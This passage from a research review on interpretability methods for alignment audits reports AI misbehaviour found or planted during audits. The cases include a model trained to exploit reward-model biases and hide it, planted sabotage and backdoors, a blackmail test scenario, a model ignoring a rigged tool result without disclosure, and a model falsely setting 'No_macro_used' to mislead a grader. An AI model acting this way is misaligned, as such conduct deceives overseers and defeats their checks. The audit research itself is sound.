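The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The plausibility of the control's claims also fell by almost two-thirds during reinforcement learning.

The experimenters suggest two explanations. One is that a few true elements are enough for reconstruction. Both NLAs usually identified the last token correctly, which helps greatly, and an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes that token, reached 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as "James" did for men's names. Both may be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

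Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the training set was small too. The Opus 4.6 descriptions were much more accurate than even the control's, although their variance explained was lower, at 0.61. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to larger models, but this comparison is further evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

### Whether reconstruction training makes descriptions less accurate

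In the control, the only other part of the reward was the KL penalty, which pulled the verbalizer back toward its more accurate starting point. The reward for reconstruction therefore probably caused the fall in plausibility. The same reward slightly improved the NLA that started from false statements, so it doesn't always favor falsehood. It favors descriptions that help the reconstructor, and these can be less accurate than summaries written by a model given the text.

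Lek and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text, but unsupported claims and writing defects increased. They combined these two problems into one index, which correlated with variance explained at between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't establish a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for the Claude models, although the writing got worse.

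The descriptions also lose some useful information with longer training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 training steps. All their test scores improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved math problems and about when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction more may have displaced details an auditor would care about.

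### Rewarding true claims

If false claims were necessary for good reconstruction, penalizing them should lower the variance explained. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a test that added a reward for using names and numbers that appear in the original text. Over 800 further steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared in the original text rose from 12.4 to 41.7 percent, while the variance explained went from 0.413 to 0.419. The test covered only one model, with fairly poor reconstruction, and the reward checked only for matching words, so a description could use the right name and still make a false claim about the person.

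Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones more generally. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the one trained with this reward mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. Applying the reward for only a final 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness. Most other test scores held up, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

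Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. In the original task, a description is rewarded only if it improves the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the best guess does not improve. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor removes noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", knowing that the original is horizontal shows that it was "right". This change kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

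Requiring a sparse code made SAE reconstructions less accurate, whereas training these open-model NLAs to reconstruct activations accurately made their descriptions less accurate. The experiments with modified rewards suggest that much of this loss in the descriptions is avoidable, because rewarding reconstruction alone does little to favor true details over false ones that work equally well.

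## What an audit can conclude from describable units

An alignment audit investigates whether a language model has undesired behaviors or goals, often before release. Auditors draw several kinds of conclusion from a model's units, and some require much more faithfulness than others. A misleading unit can still lead an auditor to the right training file, but it could invalidate a claim that the model has no hidden goal.

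| Conclusion | Example | Fatal errors | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | "Faulty training data may explain this" | None, though a false lead wastes time | Confirm the suspicion without using the units |
| Presence claim | "The model represents this as a test" | The unit is active without the property, or the tool adds the property itself | Train a probe, or vary the input and see whether the unit responds |
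| Causal claim | "The model ignored the tool because it already had an answer" | The unit accompanies the cause but plays no part in it | Intervene on the original model |
| Absence claim | "The model has no hidden objective" | The units omit the property, or the auditor overlooks the unit for it | Plant known traits and count how many the audit finds, or use a method with different blind spots |

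Absorption shows why claims that a feature is present and claims that it is absent have different requirements. Suppose a latent for deception is active on most lies but never on lies about money. Its activity can still support a claim that deception is present. But an auditor who saw no activity in a conversation about investments could be wrong to conclude that the model was being honest.

### A lead from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

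Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic investigated this with NLA descriptions before releasing the model. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

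The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This finding would be true even if many of the descriptions were false, because anyone with access to the data can check it. It doesn't prove that those examples caused the behavior, because that would require a second training run without them.

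Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA is useful here because the auditor doesn't have to ask it a question. They compare it with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Asking an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker would have suggested the answer. In their tests, simple rewording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a response on electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

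### Known and unknown concepts

An auditor who already knows what to look for can often use a simpler tool than an SAE. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons of SAEs with other methods. In one, Kantamneni and co-authors trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read SAE latents did no better than probes that read Gemma 2 9B's activations directly. The latents also gave no advantage when labeled examples were scarce or partly wrong, where a ready-made list of candidate properties might have helped.

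Wu and co-authors tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. SAEs were worse at detecting the concepts than four other methods, including probes and asking a language model whether the concept was in the text. Prompting and finetuning (further training of a finished model) were also better than SAEs at making the model write about a chosen concept.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared simple probes with detectors built from SAE latents for identifying harmful requests. The probes performed better, particularly on kinds of request that the training examples didn't include. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) described a broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and judges its progress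 by experiment.

Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to lost information. The reconstruction omits some of what is in the activation, so a classifier that reads the latents has less information to use. This is a good reason to prefer a probe when labeled examples exist, but many auditors don't have any.

Shone and Dunlap found a similar result with neurons. Without labeled examples, they used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons based on what makes each one fire and what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

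Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. "Unknown" here means that the researcher can't name the relevant concept in advance. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher might not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. To train a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept first. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, which an algorithm can rank by how well they predict clicks. An auditor could similarly rank latents by how well they predict a suspicious behavior to get a list of leads.

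### The hidden-objective game

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created a model that exploits flaws in reward models and hides this. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models. These included giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate and lower ratings to answers that advise people to see a doctor.

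Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. The model also showed other behaviors it had learned reward models would rate highly, even though training had not reinforced them. This suggests it had acquired a general objective, not just 47 separate habits.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the objective. Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. Researchers can repeat such tests on an open version of the model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

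The game seems to support using SAEs for discovery, but the SAEs' success depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Bricken and co-authors in which AI agents conducted the audit. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

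Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another version on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text, without the invented documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor, with a different set of tools in each condition. An audit succeeded if the auditor established that the model knew its odd behaviors exploited documented biases in reward models.

Agents with the NLA could succeed without any training data. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of activations across the response, and found some that mentioned known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. Their evidence included latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

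This result counts against the view that SAEs suit discovery, because the hidden objective was the kind of concept the auditor could not name in advance. Bricken's result supports the explanation that the SAE lacked the right training data, but an auditor looking for something unknown can't tell which rare documents that data must include.

The NLA had its own advantage because it started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained something of what that model had learned from the invented documents. The verbalizer might have drawn mentions of reward-model biases from those weights, even where the activation didn't represent them. This matters little when the auditor uses the output only as a lead, since the auditor discovers the objective either way, but it would undermine a claim that the model was representing those biases at a particular token.

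The benefit also depended on the other tools available. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the invented documents were, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The NLA did not help these agents, but it did help agents with access to all the training data, which tended to search the later stages first. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

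### Does the model represent a test as a test?

Evaluation awareness means a model recognizes it is being tested, which could lead it to behave better than it would in ordinary use. One Anthropic test measures whether Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model refused and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

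Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by reading descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript's responses. They counted a transcript as positive if a grader found evaluation awareness in any of those descriptions. Two of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4 percent rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

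A transcript counts as aware if any one of its descriptions mentions a test, so false alarms are a concern. If one description in 100 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 39 percent of transcripts would count as aware. The coding transcripts suggest that errors are much rarer than that. But two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a result just above 5 percent means little.

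Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the measure changes when awareness should change. In one experiment, they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations. This raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting the direction lowered it. In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts for 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measured rate never rose and tended to fall, although several differences were within noise.

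Neither experiment settles what the model believed. The NLA reads the activations the researchers altered, so it might detect the added direction even if the model would never use it. Rewriting a question also removes its exam format, which a model could detect without suspecting that its own behavior is being tested. Together, the experiments support the claim that, across whole evaluations, Opus 4.6 represents something related to testing more often than it writes about it. They don't support a conclusion about any single transcript. The researchers also warn that a measured rate of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

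### What caused a particular answer

In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, then later retrieved that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result. The graph is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer's wording, but it estimates causes using latents that have their own errors. A more direct test would suppress the "ends in 91" latents in the original model and check whether it then reports 492.

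The researchers also inferred that the model had not planned to deceive the user, because the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy. That inference relies on an absence claim, because it assumes that an earlier plan would have appeared in the descriptions. The attribution graph shows where the number came from, but it isn't evidence about the model's intent.

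Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its safety report on the model, describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. Anyone reading the code can see that the model broke the rule and made a false statement, so only the claim about its motive depends on the NLA.

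As further evidence about such motives, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the experiment with odd and even numbers, in which editing "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus 4.6's answers. The experiment shows that a representation of reward can influence a model's choices, but it involved a different model and an artificial task. The researchers also report that the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate with the public version of Opus 4.6.

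In these two audits, the units helped explain behavior that was visible in the transcripts. Anthropic did not need a complete list of the model's features for this, and could check at least part of each explanation another way.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Steering with a neuron shows that its output vector can change the model's behavior, but the neuron may have been inactive when the model gave the answer under investigation. To show that the neuron caused that answer, an auditor has to remove its contribution on the same prompt and see whether the answer changes.

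### How much finding nothing is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a particular hidden trait. If the model has the trait, there is a 60 percent chance that the dictionary has a unit for it, and the auditor finds that unit, when it exists, 70 percent of the time. There are no false alarms.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the trait. The dictionary has a unit for it in 120 of these, and the auditor finds the unit in 84. The auditor finds nothing in the other 116 models with the trait, or in any of the 800 without it. If an audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has the trait is therefore 116 / (116 + 800), or about 12.7 percent. The table shows how this would change if the audit were better.

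| Audit | Finds the trait if it is there | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 42% | 12.7% |
| A second auditor searches the same dictionary | 55% | 10.2% |
| The auditor never overlooks a unit | 60% | 9.1% |
| An unrelated method with the same success rate is added | 66% | 7.8% |
| The dictionary always has the unit | 70% | 7.0% |

A second auditor with the same dictionary helps less than a second method, because both auditors fail whenever the dictionary lacks the unit. The row for the unrelated method assumes the two methods fail independently, which is optimistic for a model that has learned to hide the trait. To lower the probability to 1 percent, an audit would have to find the trait about 96 percent of the time when it is present.

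False alarms weaken positive findings too. If the auditor mistook a unit for evidence of the trait in 10 percent of the models without it, there would be 80 false discoveries alongside the 84 real ones. Only about half of the discoveries would then be correct, and the auditor would have to check them by other means to tell which.

Nobody knows figures like the 60 and 70 percent for a real hidden trait. Researchers can estimate their product, the 42 percent, by planting traits and counting how many an audit finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to the user. Asking the models about these behaviors does not reveal them. *AuditBench* also includes an agent that audits models with whatever tools it is given, so researchers can test the same auditor with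 and without a particular kind of unit.

Such estimates may not hold for a developer's next model. The 56 models share 14 behaviors, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated models would. Training a model on a single behavior may also leave clearer traces than the long and varied training of a commercial model.

Anthropic tested its own audits on three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when used inside Anthropic but generally not elsewhere, so an audit could miss the behavior by testing the wrong situations. But Anthropic did not train them to avoid detection, so finding all three would be only weak evidence that an audit could find a model that was trying to hide its sabotage.

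### Places an auditor might not look

The 70 percent in the example represents many small choices, including which layer to study. For Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. The researchers also used the two-thirds depth for their general tests on Opus 4.6 and two Haiku models. An auditor who used that depth and did not already know about the hidden objective could easily have missed it.

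An audit can also miss a trait because it reads only some of the tokens. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. If signs of a trait appear on 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The blackmail test suggests that this problem is real. In it, the NLA measure found evaluation awareness less often than the model stated it in writing. Sampling explains part of the shortfall, since each written statement took up a small part of a long response. But the descriptions also missed the awareness at tokens right next to these statements, so a larger random sample might not have eliminated the shortfall.

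An NLA may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to state its trigger even though other tools can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find such a trigger.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself narrows the search for hidden behaviors. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in finetuned models with the same neuron before finetuning. Some of the models had planted backdoors, and others had picked up broader misbehavior from narrow training. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and some of the methods used only the weights, so the auditor did not need to guess the right prompt. The comparison can reveal only what finetuning changed, so it can't rule out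 a trait the model already had.

An auditor can also use units to refute someone else's claim that something is absent from a model. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, then check that it does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how. An auditor can refute a claim of removal without understanding every neuron, because evidence that some of the knowledge remains is enough.

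### Why Anthropic moved away from full decomposition

A complete and faithful decomposition would help most with claims that something is absent from a model, since an auditor could check every part. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working toward one. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team's priorities had shifted over the previous year, citing the needs of current safety work first among several reasons. Developers need to understand misaligned behavior, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, developers more urgently need tools that read activations.

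Another reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and developers have to find out why and explain it to the public. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context influenced it. So the team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into writing and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. It also does basic research on how models think and generalize.

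These reasons concern what is useful soon and don't show that full decomposition is impossible. The investigations mostly require leads, presence claims and causal claims about a known incident, which researchers can check without describing the rest of the model. But a developer who treats a lack of alerts from a monitor as a sign that nothing is wrong is making an absence claim, and needs to know how often the monitor misses problems.

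### What an audit report should disclose

An audit report should give the reconstruction error on the inputs the auditors examined and the average error on ordinary text. A dictionary might leave 15 percent of the variance unexplained on ordinary documents and 45 percent on jailbreaks. An active latent could still be informative on a jailbreak, but an inactive one would be much weaker evidence than it is on ordinary text. The report should also state how much the model's predictions change when it runs on the reconstructions. A certified bound on average loss can't replace these measurements, because it applies only to text from the same source as the test data. An auditor who works with neurons has no reconstruction error to report, but should state how much of the behavior the selected neurons account for.

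Auditors should report coverage of rare concepts separately, since a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing most of the rare features. To measure this coverage, they can plant traits of varying rarity and report how many they find. They should also list the layers and tokens they examined and describe the text they used to train the dictionary or NLA. For the Haiku 3.5 model, a reader would need these details to know that an SAE trained on generic text might have no latent for the hidden objective.

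The report should include every intervention the auditors tried, including the failures, and the size of each effect. A large change to a unit can disrupt a model whatever the unit represents, so auditors should compare the result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time, so a reader shown one successful couplet would think the edit was more reliable than it was.

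Finally, the report should include the same auditor's results without the units, given the same time and the same access to the model and its training data. Suppose an agent finds 30 of 50 planted traits with the units and 25 without them. The difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the test would not show that the units had helped.
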